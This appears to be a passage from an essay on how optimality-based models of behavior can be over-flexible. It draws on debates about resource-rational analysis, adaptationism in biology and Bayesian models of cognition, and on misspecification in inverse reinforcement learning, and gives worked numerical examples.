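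The obvious objection is that a modeler who is free to choose the cost of effort can excuse any mistake. For example, a person might be able to answer a question with either a careful method that is right 95 percent of the time or a quick one that is right 70 percent of the time. A right answer earns a dollar, so the careful method earns 25 cents more on average. The modeler can call either choice resource-rational by setting the cost of the extra effort above 25 cents if the person uses the quick method and below 25 cents if the person uses the careful one.

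But suppose someone has measured beforehand that the careful method takes eight seconds longer, and that this person could earn five cents a second doing something else. The careful method then costs an extra 40 cents. When the answer is worth two dollars, the careful method earns 50 cents more before subtracting that cost. The model now predicts the quick method when the answer is worth one dollar and the careful method when it is worth two, so a person who did the opposite would refute it.

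An unmeasured cost still rules out some behavior if it must stay the same across situations. If a person used the careful method for one dollar and the quick method for two, the careful method's extra cost would have to be below 25 cents in the first case and above 50 cents in the second. The objection is therefore strongest against modelers who choose a new cost for each situation. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make a similar complaint in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They point out that the approach assumes different kinds of limits for memory, attention and language without restricting what counts as a limit, and they warn that this may lead to overfitting. They prefer to assume a single limit everywhere, on how much information a system can carry.

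In research on quick perceptual decisions, modelers added assumptions about timing and effort after people's behavior differed from the optimum. In a typical experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. The standard model adds up evidence until the total for one side crosses a threshold. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) derived the threshold that earns the most, and Lieder and Griffiths report that people collect more evidence than that before they answer. According to Howes and colleagues, Holmes and Cohen then suggested that people may misjudge time in a way that makes them wait longer, and that finely adjusting the threshold may take more effort than the small gain is worth.

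Howes and colleagues consider this a successful use of the method. It produced two reasonable hypotheses, but the slow answers that prompted them can't also confirm them. The timing hypothesis looks easier to test, because a researcher can use a separate task to measure how well each person judges short intervals, then check whether the worst judges wait the longest.

Vision research has better examples of limits that researchers fixed in advance. Howes and colleagues mention analyses of eye movements that take the distribution of rods and cones on the retina as given. Anatomists can establish this distribution without looking at the behavior the model is meant to explain, so the modeler can't adjust it to fit. Researchers can also measure the environment independently of that behavior. Zednik and Jäkel describe how Yang and Purves (2003) used a laser scanner to measure how far away objects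 are in everyday scenes, and found that some well-known spatial illusions make sense as adaptations to those distances.

These measurements constrain the visual system's abilities and the conditions it faces, but they don't determine λ, the weight given to mental effort. The reply to the objection is weakest here. Lieder and Griffiths agree that modelers should ideally measure all limits independently, but acknowledge that they often have to estimate them by fitting. They call revising the limits a "double-edged sword", since a careless modeler could explain truly irrational behavior by a limit that doesn't exist. When independent measurements are unavailable, they recommend judging the model by how well it predicts phenomena it wasn't designed for, and testing the assumed limit in later research.

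The same advice applies to an IRL model that penalizes a mouse for every step. A researcher who sets the penalty by measuring how much energy the mouse uses in running has one fewer parameter to adjust when the inferred reward predicts the mouse's behavior poorly.

### The dispute over adaptation in biology

Biologists had this argument before psychologists did. Many of them study behavior by assuming that natural selection has made it nearly optimal, for example that a bird forages in the way that yields the most energy per hour. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) criticized biologists for dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a purpose for each one. They complained that when one explanation fails, biologists try another of the same kind, and that when a trait seems badly designed, biologists call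 it a compromise between competing demands.

The spandrels in the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome, as in St Mark's in Venice. Putting a dome on rounded arches always creates these spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits may likewise be by-products, or may result from chance or from the way embryos develop. Behavior can be a by-product too. A rat might turn right because one of its legs is slightly weaker, and a program that can only search for rewards would infer that the rat values right turns.

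John Maynard Smith had answered part of this criticism a year earlier, in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). An optimality model makes assumptions about what the animal can do, what selection maximizes and how offspring inherit the trait. Maynard Smith argued that comparing the model with data tests these assumptions, but doesn't test whether nature optimizes, because the model assumes that from the start. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith (1990) defended the method in the same way in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology*. They wrote that biologists use such models to understand adaptations, not to show that selection produces the best solution.

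Parker's work on dung flies is a well-known example. The longer a male mates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for the next female. Parker measured how quickly the gains fall off and how long males spend finding and guarding a female. From this he calculated that a male should mate for about 41 minutes. Males actually mated for about 36. On Maynard Smith's view, the five-minute difference means that the model has left something out, but it isn't evidence about whether selection optimizes.

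This is a good defense of the method and of specific hypotheses. But if biologists never count a failed model against the general claim of optimality, they can't treat the success of models like Parker's as evidence for it, however many succeed.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober thought biologists should also test the general claim, and proposed a way to do so in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994). The biologist takes a model in which natural selection is the only force that matters and derives a numerical prediction for one trait. The data must match the number closely, not just lie in the right direction. The biologist also checks whether individuals in the population fit the prediction equally well, because if some fit and others don't, the trait has not reached its optimum. The biologist then repeats this for many traits and counts how often the models succeed.

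The count is informative only if failed predictions still count as failures, because a biologist who adds a new constraint after every miss would end up with a perfect score. The choice of traits also affects the count, since biologists tend to study the ones that look well designed. A match between prediction and behavior doesn't prove that the behavior exists because it is optimal. Zednik and Jäkel cite the philosopher David Danks, who pointed out that people may act optimally by historical accident or because they have no other options.

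Natural selection is also only one of the processes that could make behavior optimal. *The roots of rationality* lists six: thinking, learning, development, market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. Each works only under certain conditions. Lieder and Griffiths note that evolution needs strong selection pressure over a long time and that learning needs enough relevant experience. If many mechanisms do almost equally well, neither process will necessarily find the best one.

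A researcher who infers a reward from one mouse only has to assume that this mouse chooses roughly as the choice rule requires in this maze, not that the general claim is true. The conditions that Lieder and Griffiths describe help the researcher judge whether that assumption is likely to hold. They cite evidence that people make better use of their limited resources as they get to know a new environment. If mice are similar, the assumption is safer for a mouse that has run the maze daily for weeks than for one on its first run.

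## The criticism of Bayesian models of the mind, and the replies

Psychologists and neuroscientists have debated flexible optimality models at length in their dispute over Bayesian models of perception and thought. Researchers who use IRL usually fix the agent's beliefs and adjust the reward until the observed behavior is nearly optimal under it. Bayesian modelers more often fix the utility, for example by assuming that people want to be accurate, and adjust the prior or the likelihood.

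*Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that all behavior is consistent with Bayesian rationality if the modeler can freely choose the prior, the likelihood and the utility function. Between 2011 and 2013, three pairs of critics argued that modelers had in fact used this freedom.

### Jones and Love on where the psychology is

Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) attacked what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behavior from rational principles alone. In Hahn's summary, they complained that modelers rarely use measurements of the environment or of mental processes to constrain their models, and that many models repeat theories psychologists already had. They also thought Bayesian inference itself is trivial, a kind of vote counting.

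To see why, take someone comparing two hypotheses after several independent observations:

log [P(H₁|data)/P(H₂|data)] = log [P(H₁)/P(H₂)] + Σ log [P(observation|H₁)/P(observation|H₂)]

Each observation shifts the odds toward one hypothesis or the other. Suppose one bag holds three red chips for every white one, and another holds three white chips for every red one. Every red chip drawn multiplies the odds of the first bag by 3, and every white chip divides them by 3. If the bags start out equally likely, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the first after five red chips and three white ones. A modeler who claims that people reason this way says little about the mind without also specifying which hypotheses people consider and how they calculate the odds.

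Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories shows how much can depend on such additions. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten objects into categories and about 52 trillion ways to sort twenty, so the model has to approximate the ideal answer. Hahn notes that different approximations lead to different predictions. If one set of predictions fits people's behavior, it may be because of the approximation rather than the rational principle.

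In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that Bayesian Fundamentalism does not exist. They wrote that Bayesian researchers already study algorithms, pay attention to the environment and compare several models. That may be true of the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a reader judge a particular model.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, gave a better answer to the complaint that Bayesian models repeat old theories. Psychologists had disagreed about whether people categorize a new object by comparing it with remembered examples or with a typical case. Ashby and Alfonso-Reese (1995) showed that the two accounts correspond to two methods that statisticians had already studied for estimating a probability distribution, so psychologists could use the statisticians' results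 to work out when each would do better. Restating an old theory can therefore add to it, though it doesn't show that people's categories are optimal.

Hahn answers the complaint about missing constraints with models that have no free parameters. In one experiment, Harris and Hahn asked people to judge where a body lay from the reports of unreliable witnesses, and the task fixed the priors. These cases show that Bayesian models don't have to be flexible. But they come from tasks that are openly about probability, in which the experimenter can supply the numbers in the instructions, which isn't possible with mice.

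### Bowers and Davis on assumptions that follow the data

The best example in Bowers and Davis is about speed. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) explained this by a prior that favors slow movement. The worse the evidence, the more the prior counts. In the simplest version, in which the prior centers on zero and both distributions are bell-shaped, a car moving at speed v appears to move at

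v / (1 + variance of the evidence/variance of the prior)

If the ratio is 1/9 on a clear day and 1/3 in fog, a car going 60 km/h seems to be going 54 km/h on the clear day and 45 km/h in the fog.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. They also added a function that turns actual contrast into perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis found no justification for it except that it improved the fit. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2006) reported that people often overestimate the speed of fast-moving objects at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) remarked that a Bayesian model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds. So the approach could have explained the illusion whether low contrast made objects look slower or faster.

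Another of their examples is effectively an inferred reward, though it isn't called one. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) proposed that goalkeepers also care about how they will feel afterwards, and that conceding a goal feels worse if they never jumped. Bowers and Davis call this reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have concluded that the goalkeepers were optimally preventing goals. The proposal would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict that goalkeepers wait more often when nobody is watching, and then tested that prediction.

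Griffiths and colleagues replied that critics should distinguish a model from a theoretical framework. An experiment can refute a model, which makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, but it can't directly refute a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. They classed the Bayesian approach as a framework, like connectionism, which explains thought by networks of simple units, and the germ theory of disease. Scientists keep a framework if it leads to new predictions that prove correct, and drop it if its models need constant patching.

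Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian models are more flexible than others, and argued that their assumptions are just easier to see. For example, the speed at which people recognize a word increases roughly with the logarithm of how often it occurs, and they pointed out that connectionist modelers put the logarithm into their models because it fits the data. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* that they had never claimed Bayesian models had more free parameters, and had singled out these models because supporters often claim they have fewer.

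### Marcus and Davis on changing the model with the task

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (not the Davis who wrote with Bowers) argued in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* (2013) that Bayesian researchers pick tasks on which people do well, and then pick whatever version of the model fits each task.

Marcus and Davis illustrate the first charge with a study by Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011), who asked people whether towers of blocks would fall. The answers fitted a model in which people understand Newtonian physics and make mistakes only because they see the blocks' positions imprecisely. Marcus and Davis applied this model to a balance beam, which depends on the same physics. The model predicted that people would almost always be right, but children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the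 weights and ignoring their distance from the middle.

For the second charge, they compared how researchers had built models for different tasks:

| Task | Source of the probabilities | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tower of blocks will fall | Theory and measurement, with the amount of visual noise tuned afterwards | Most probable answer |
| Which object a speaker means | Information theory for the words, people's judgments for the objects | In proportion to probability |
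| How long a poem or a life will be | Records for most questions, a curve tuned to people's answers for one | Median |
| What a new word covers | A model based on people's ratings of how much objects differ | Most probable answer |

The choice of decision rule can greatly change a model's predictions. Frank and Goodman (2012) showed people a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue", which fits two objects, or "circle", which fits one. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific the words are, so their model predicted "circle" two thirds of the time. When people bet on which word they would use, they put 67 percent on "circle". Under the rule that Marcus and Davis consider standard in decision theory, speakers always choose the best word, so the model would have predicted 100 percent.

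The predictions for listeners differ even more. Someone with $100 to bet hears "blue" and has to guess which object the speaker means:

| Assumed rule | Bet on the blue square | Bet on the blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener both choose in proportion | $43 | $57 |
| Speaker always chooses the best word | $100 | $0 |
| Speaker chooses in proportion, listener bets on the likelier object | $0 | $100 |

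Both of the speaker's rules are the soft-optimal rule at different temperatures. If the value of a word is the logarithm of its specificity, the speaker chooses "circle" 67 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 80 percent at 0.5, and 100 percent near zero. The complaint is therefore that nobody fixed the temperature in advance. Anyone who infers a reward from soft-optimal choices has the same problem, and could reduce it by estimating the temperature in one task and using the same value in the next.

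Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, replied that these points were useful to consider but did not reveal a systematic problem with probabilistic models. They are right that a few studies chosen by critics can't show how common the problem is. But one of those studies is hard to dismiss, because Griffiths and colleagues had cited it as an example of a properly constrained model.

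In that study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people questions such as how long a poem is if a friend's favorite line is line 5. They took the prior from an online collection of poems, so they could not adjust it to people's answers. Marcus and Davis objected instead to the likelihood, which assumed that every line of a poem is equally likely to be someone's favorite. In a collection of favorite passages, they found mostly first and last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. Someone who knows this and hears that the favorite is line 5 should suspect that line 5 is the last line.

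The question about films has a similar problem. People had to predict a film's total earnings after hearing that it had made $10 million so far. The model assumed that someone is equally likely to hear the running total at any point in the film's earnings, but successful films make most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took in $158 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone could have heard that it had made $10 million. Marcus and Davis argue that with a more realistic assumption, the best predictions are much lower and people's answers are too high. Whether those answers counted as optimal therefore depended on the choice of likelihood, even though the researchers had measured the prior.

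A good fit also didn't rule out simpler explanations. Bowers and Davis report that Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) fitted the same answers equally well by assuming that each person relied on just two remembered cases. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) then ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better than this simpler model. That was a useful test, although Bowers and Davis think the simpler model was too weak an alternative.

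### Whether the distinction answers the charge

The distinction between models and frameworks answers the claim that the Bayesian approach is unscientific because no experiment could refute it. It also correctly describes what happened with the speed illusion. Thompson and colleagues' result counted against one prior, and researchers were free to try another.

But it doesn't settle whether a model succeeds because its claim of optimality is right or because its other assumptions were adjusted to fit the data. Bowers and Davis give the example of the Bayesian reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognize words. Its prior was originally how often a word occurs. Norris then allowed the prior to include the age at which people learn a word, and he and his colleagues explained the effect of briefly flashing a word beforehand as a temporary change in the prior. They also revised, more than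 once, how the model codes letters. The claim that readers are nearly optimal stayed the same throughout. As with optimality models in biology, successes can't support such a claim if failures never count against it. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) extends this complaint to any approach that calls judgments rational only after seeing the data.

Griffiths and colleagues judge a framework by whether it produces new predictions or only ad hoc fixes, which is a fair way to judge such a series of models. By their standard, the best-known Bayesian account of reasoning has a mixed record. In the Wason task, people see cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and have to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Logically, they should turn over the A and the 7, but many choose the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater (1994) showed that the A and the 2 are the most informative cards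 if As and 2s are rare.

Schroyens and Schaeken (2003) then reviewed 65 experiments on related inferences, and the model could fit the results only if As were common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people interpret the two kinds of task differently. Bowers and Davis consider this an ad hoc fix. Hahn replies that before this model, psychologists who studied reasoning had only a collection of qualitative effects, and that afterwards its rivals had to make numerical predictions too. Both descriptions are fair. The model did make research on reasoning more precise, but that isn't evidence that people assume As are rare.

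### Giving up the question of optimality

Defenders of optimality had complained that critics picked a few weak papers, so Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed a large literature on perceptual decisions that fall short of the optimum. In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), they sorted these decisions into eight classes. For example, people place the boundary between two answers badly and fail to adjust it when conditions change. They also trade speed against accuracy poorly, give the wrong weights to evidence from different senses, and misjudge how confident they should be.

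Rahnev and Denison proposed that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal, partly because the answer depends on how they define "optimal". Researchers should instead build detailed models of the observer, with a likelihood, a prior, a cost function and a decision rule, and test them across many tasks. For example, the person in the previous section called bars longer than 11.35 cm B-bars, when the best boundary was 11 cm. On this proposal, researchers should test whether the prior that explains this boundary also predicts what the person does in another task, rather than ask whether some prior makes 11.35 cm optimal.

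Some Bayesian modelers moved in the same direction. Frank (2013) separates the claim that a mental process is the best possible solution to a problem from a weaker claim of rationality. *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015) discusses a proposal by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers to keep Bayesian models but drop the claim of optimality. Their proposal removes the conflict with evidence that people make mistakes, but it does not answer the criticism that the models are too flexible. A prior that merely describes someone's behavior is a fitted parameter, and it is justified only if it helps predict something new.

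*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) restates the criticism for neuroscience. Mangalam argues that researchers switch between treating Bayesian inference as a metaphor and as a mechanism in the brain, depending on which objection they face. The article's glossary lists terms whose meanings shift in this way. For example, "precision" can mean either a person's confidence or a change in how strongly neurons respond. Mangalam is especially critical of the free energy principle, Karl Friston's attempt to derive perception, action and learning from a single quantity that organisms minimize.

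The complaint about shifting terms is useful, but the general verdict is too broad. Mangalam acknowledges that theories of the Bayesian brain range from literal claims about neural circuits to convenient descriptions of behavior, and these need different tests. van der Helm (2020), in *Dubious Claims about Simplicity and Likelihood*, had already distinguished these kinds of theory. He agrees that the free energy approach hardly makes falsifiable predictions, but thinks most Bayesian models in cognitive science are more modest tools for fitting and extrapolating data, in which the modeler is free to choose the probabilities. In some research on visual perception, modelers give up part of that freedom.

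### From accommodation to prediction

Natural scenes contain more vertical and horizontal edges than slanted ones. A Bayesian observer who knows this should see a line tilted slightly from vertical as more upright than it is. People often overestimate the tilt instead, which looked anti-Bayesian because the bias is away from the prior. A modeler could have accommodated this bias by assuming that people expect slanted lines, even though photographs of natural scenes show fewer of them.

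In *A Bayesian observer model constrained by efficient coding can explain 'anti-Bayesian' percepts* (2015), Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker instead added a constraint from efficient coding, the idea that a nervous system with limited capacity measures common stimuli more precisely than rare ones. In their model, the noise at a tilt θ has a standard deviation of σ/p(θ), where p is the prior and σ sets the overall amount of noise. A modeler who chooses the prior therefore also chooses the likelihood.

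This can push percepts away from the prior. Suppose the visual system registers a tilt of 10 degrees. Lines that are more slanted produce noisier signals, so the signal could have come from a line well beyond 10 degrees more easily than from one equally far on the vertical side. The likelihood has a long tail pointing away from vertical. If the noise is small and the observer reports the average of the possibilities, this tail outweighs the pull of the prior, and the bias is approximately

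b(θ) = (σ²/2) × d/dθ [1/p(θ)²]

Between vertical and 45 degrees, p falls, so 1/p² rises and the bias points away from vertical.

The discrimination threshold, D(θ), is the smallest difference in tilt that people can reliably detect. It is proportional to the noise, σ/p(θ). Substituting it into the equation removes the prior altogether:

b(θ) ∝ d/dθ [D(θ)²]

Wei and Stocker (2017) published this relation in *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*. Researchers can measure discriminability by asking people which of two lines is more tilted, and measure bias in a separate experiment by asking how tilted a single line looks.

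In an invented example, the thresholds at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees from vertical are 1, 1.5, 2 and 2 degrees. Their squares are 1, 2.25, 4 and 4, which rise by 1.25, then 1.75, then 0. If people overestimate tilts between 0 and 10 degrees by 1 degree on average, they should overestimate tilts between 10 and 20 degrees by 1.4 degrees and show no average bias for tilts between 20 and 30 degrees.

A modeler who can choose the prior and the likelihood separately can combine almost any pattern of biases with any pattern of thresholds. The added constraint rules out most of these combinations. Under it, people can't have a bias where their thresholds are constant, and the bias can change direction only where the thresholds switch between rising and falling. Wei and Stocker found that the relation agreed with a wide range of published measurements. Most of those data already existed, so this was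 not strictly a forecast, but they could adjust only one constant for each set of measurements.

That constant still depends on the utility function, which leaves some freedom. If the observer reports the most probable tilt instead of the average, the same calculation gives a bias half as large in the opposite direction. The direction of the bias alone is therefore a weak test of the theory. A stronger test is how the bias varies from one tilt to the next.

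Michael Hahn and Wei (2024) loosened the constraint in *A unifying theory explains seemingly contradictory biases in perceptual estimation*. They let the prior differ from the distribution that shaped the visual system's precision. For an observer who reports the average, with D now standing for the standard deviation of the noise, the bias becomes

b(θ) = D(θ)² × d/dθ [log p(θ)] + d/dθ [D(θ)²]

The first term pulls percepts toward the prior, and the second pushes them away from where precision is highest. The model also includes a third effect near the ends of a limited range. This version can fit more patterns than the earlier one, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. But a researcher can still measure D separately, which determines the second term and leaves only the prior to infer.

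Efficient coding also supplied some of the independent evidence that Bowers and Davis had said was missing from the research on speed. In *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons in Area MT*, Ling-Qi Zhang and Stocker (2022) inferred a slow-speed prior from people's judgments. This prior closely matched the precision with which neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the brain encode different speeds.

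The decision rule remains a problem. In the small-noise calculation with efficient coding, a slow-speed prior makes blurred objects look slower if the observer reports the most probable speed, but faster if the observer reports the average. Explaining the bias in perceived tilt requires the observer to report the average. If modelers simply switch rules between tilt and speed, Marcus and Davis's complaint applies to them too. An experimenter could test the explanation by paying people for exact hits in one session and for small average errors in another, and checking whether their biases change as the theory predicts.

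## The assumptions that let an inferred reward be wrong

Suppose someone pays people for exact hits in one session and for small average errors in another. The theory of efficient coding predicts that their biases will change, but the biases stay the same. We can't tell from this result whether the theory is wrong, people misunderstood the payments, or they were unable to change how they see.

Inferred rewards have the same problem, because a reward implies no behavior by itself. The mouse in the first section, which valued the pellet at 1 and the chamber at 2, should have turned right on 41 percent of runs once the corridor was longer. If it still turned right on 69 percent, the inferred reward could be wrong, or the mouse might not have noticed the change or might not mind waiting.

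If a reward R and the auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply some behavior, and the animal does something else, then at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. A researcher can therefore always keep the reward by giving up an assumption. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and give up another assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune there. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and in that case Newton's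 theory was at fault. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could look for the planet. An excuse for a failed reward prediction is also acceptable as long as someone can check it without relying on the behavior it was meant to explain.

### What the agent notices and what it can do

A modeler first has to decide what counts as a state. If the state of a mouse in a maze is just its position, the model rules out any effect of hunger, time of day or the previous run on its choices. A researcher can check this assumption by comparing the mouse's choices at the same junction after different histories.

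If the state leaves out something important, the inferred reward may not match the animal's preferences at any time. Suppose a mouse turns right on 90 percent of runs when it is hungry and 10 percent when it is full, and it is hungry on half of its runs. Overall it turns right on 50 percent of runs, so a model without hunger will describe it as indifferent between the two sides, even though it strongly prefers one side on every run.

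The modeler also has to list the available actions. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post about wrong assumptions in IRL, point out that if we think an agent can do something it can't, we may conclude that it strongly values not doing it. They also describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. His reflex is evidence about his values only if it counts as an action, and we can't tell that from a recording of his movements. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that a wrong list of options can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

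### Which rewards the model allows

Next, the modeler decides what the reward may depend on. If it depends only on food, the model rules out a preference between two squares that have the same amount of food and lead to the same places. If the mouse also likes the dark and the chamber is dark, the inferred value of the food will include the value of the darkness. A separate experiment, in which the mouse chooses between a dark and a light box without food, would reveal its preference for the dark.

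Kalman's 1964 paper, *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, shows how much such a restriction can rule out. Suppose a person is balancing a stick. In a simplified version with one variable, x is how far the stick leans, u is the push the person gives it, and f is how quickly the lean grows if nobody intervenes:

dx/dt = fx + u

The person pushes back in proportion to the lean, so u = −kx, where k is called the gain. The modeler assumes that the person minimizes the total of qx² + u² over time. The first term penalizes leaning and the second penalizes effort, and q, which must be positive, is the only adjustable number. (A cost is a reward with a minus sign.) For this case, Kalman's condition is that a gain that keeps the stick up is optimal for some q exactly when

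|1 + k/(iω − f)| > 1 for every frequency ω

where i is the square root of −1. His general version uses vectors and matrices in place of k and f. The left-hand side is the factor by which the person's corrections weaken a disturbance to the push, such as a tremor of frequency ω. An optimal person therefore weakens disturbances of every frequency.

If f is 1, any gain above 1 keeps the stick from falling, but only gains above 2 satisfy the condition. At a gain of 1.5, the person's corrections turn a steady outside push of size 1 into a net push of size 2. So a person with this gain balances the stick, yet no value of q makes the behavior optimal. The best gain for a given q is 1 + √(1 + q), so a gain of 3 is optimal, but only for q = 3.

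This content comes entirely from the restriction on the cost. If the modeler also allows a term that multiplies x and u, the cost (u + 1.5x)² makes a gain of 1.5 optimal, because that gain keeps the cost at zero. This is a quadratic version of the method that rewards the agent for whatever it did.

The modeler can also keep the original form of the cost and change another assumption. A gain of 1.5 is optimal with q = 0.75 if the person believes the stick falls half as fast as it really does. It is also optimal with the same q if the person knows how the stick falls but discounts future costs at a rate of 1 per unit of time. Observing a gain of 1.5 therefore shows that at least one of the assumptions about cost, beliefs and patience is wrong. To find out which, the researcher could ask the person to predict where a falling stick will be after a short delay.

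### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists often restrict the reward by fixing its value for one anchor action in each state before estimating the others. In the maze with a hundred squares and four moves, this leaves 300 unknown rewards and 300 free probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe how a researcher can then calculate every remaining reward exactly.

An anchor picks one reward from the many that fit the behavior. Unlike Kalman's restriction, it rules out no behavior in the original environment, because every fully mixed policy still has a reward that fits it. If the researcher fixes the anchor at the wrong value, the model still fits perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong.

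Rawat and Rust discuss a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in installments. Readers can quit at any time, and the researchers assumed that quitting gives a reward of zero and ends the process. An invented story in two episodes shows what happens if such an assumption is wrong. Suppose 73 percent of people read the first episode, and 73 percent of those go on to the second. The discount factor and the temperature are both 1. One researcher assumes that quitting is always worth 0. Another thinks that giving up halfway feels bad, and sets the reward for quitting after the first episode at −1.

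| | Quitting is always worth 0 | Giving up halfway is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reading episode 1 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| Reward for reading episode 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share who read episode 1 if the publisher cancels episode 2 | 42% | 67% |

Both columns fit the original choices exactly. In the first, people put up with a dull opening to reach a good ending. In the second, they enjoy the opening and finish the story mostly to avoid leaving it unfinished. A publisher who believed the wrong one would misjudge what happens when a series ends early. This is why Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous."

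### What the agent believes

A modeler also needs the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that these beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened, and they can't explain odd behavior by assuming a convenient false belief.

People sometimes act on false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer a preference for something else, such as going for a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. The recorded action is the same under each explanation, but the explanations imply different preferences.

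Researchers can ask people what they expect to happen or, with animals, change the maze and wait until behavior stops changing from day to day. This suggests that the animal has finished learning, although it may have settled on a wrong belief. If the reward is known, researchers can also infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win. Anderson and colleagues set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

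### How much the agent cares about later rewards

The discount factor rules out some combinations of patience and impatience. An agent that gives up a small reward for a larger one a step later should make a similar sacrifice elsewhere. Researchers can measure the discount factor in a separate task by offering a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, and varying the delay. In practice, they often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, according to *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023).

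The mouse in the first section turns right on 69 percent of runs. If its discount factor is 0.9, the chamber must be worth 2 to explain this, but a researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.6 will infer that the chamber is worth 3. Both combinations fit the mouse's behavior in the short corridor. If the corridor were ten steps longer, the first would predict right turns on 41 percent of runs and the second on 27 percent.

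Skalse and Abate studied such errors in general. In their framework, a researcher assumes one relation between rewards and behavior while the agent follows another. The assumption is robust to the error if every reward the researcher could infer has the same best policies as the agent's true reward. A stricter standard also requires the inferred reward to rank all other policies correctly. They prove that none of the usual models of planning is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this result to arbitrarily small errors for a very wide class of models.

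Potential-based shaping explains how a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose the mouse's true discount factor is 0.9 and the researcher assumes 0.91. One reward that fits gives 1 for the pellet, −91 for turning right and 101.98 for the chamber. At 0.91, the long-run value of turning right is −91 + 0.91 × 101.98 = 1.8, as required. At 0.9, it is −91 + 0.9 × 101.98 = 0.78, which is less than the 1 for the pellet. So a mouse with this reward would do best to turn left, even though the reward fits perfectly at the assumed discount factor.

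The researcher got this reward by giving the chamber a potential of −100. Shaping cancels out only if the discount factor is right, and an error of 0.01 leaves 0.01 × 100 = 1 uncancelled. It also cancels only if the researcher knows where each action leads, so wrong dynamics cause the same problem.

Few people would believe that a mouse hates turning right that much. The theorems show that an inferred reward can fit the behavior well and still be badly wrong when the discount factor is slightly off, but they don't show that this typically happens. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor matters much less if the researcher rules out very large rewards or allows rewards only for food. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

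Long-term plans are another source of error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 percent of days. A model with the correct goal but a slightly wrong idea of how the person plans could easily do worse, so choosing the model that predicts more accurately may lead to the wrong reward.

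### How the agent plans

The planner, the rule that turns rewards into behavior, determines which actions count as evidence of a preference. Skalse and Abate compare the perfect maximizer and the soft-optimal agent, which they call the maximal causal entropy model, with a Boltzmann-rational agent. Both the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents take better actions more often, but the Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it will choose perfectly from then on, while the soft-optimal agent takes its own future variability into account.

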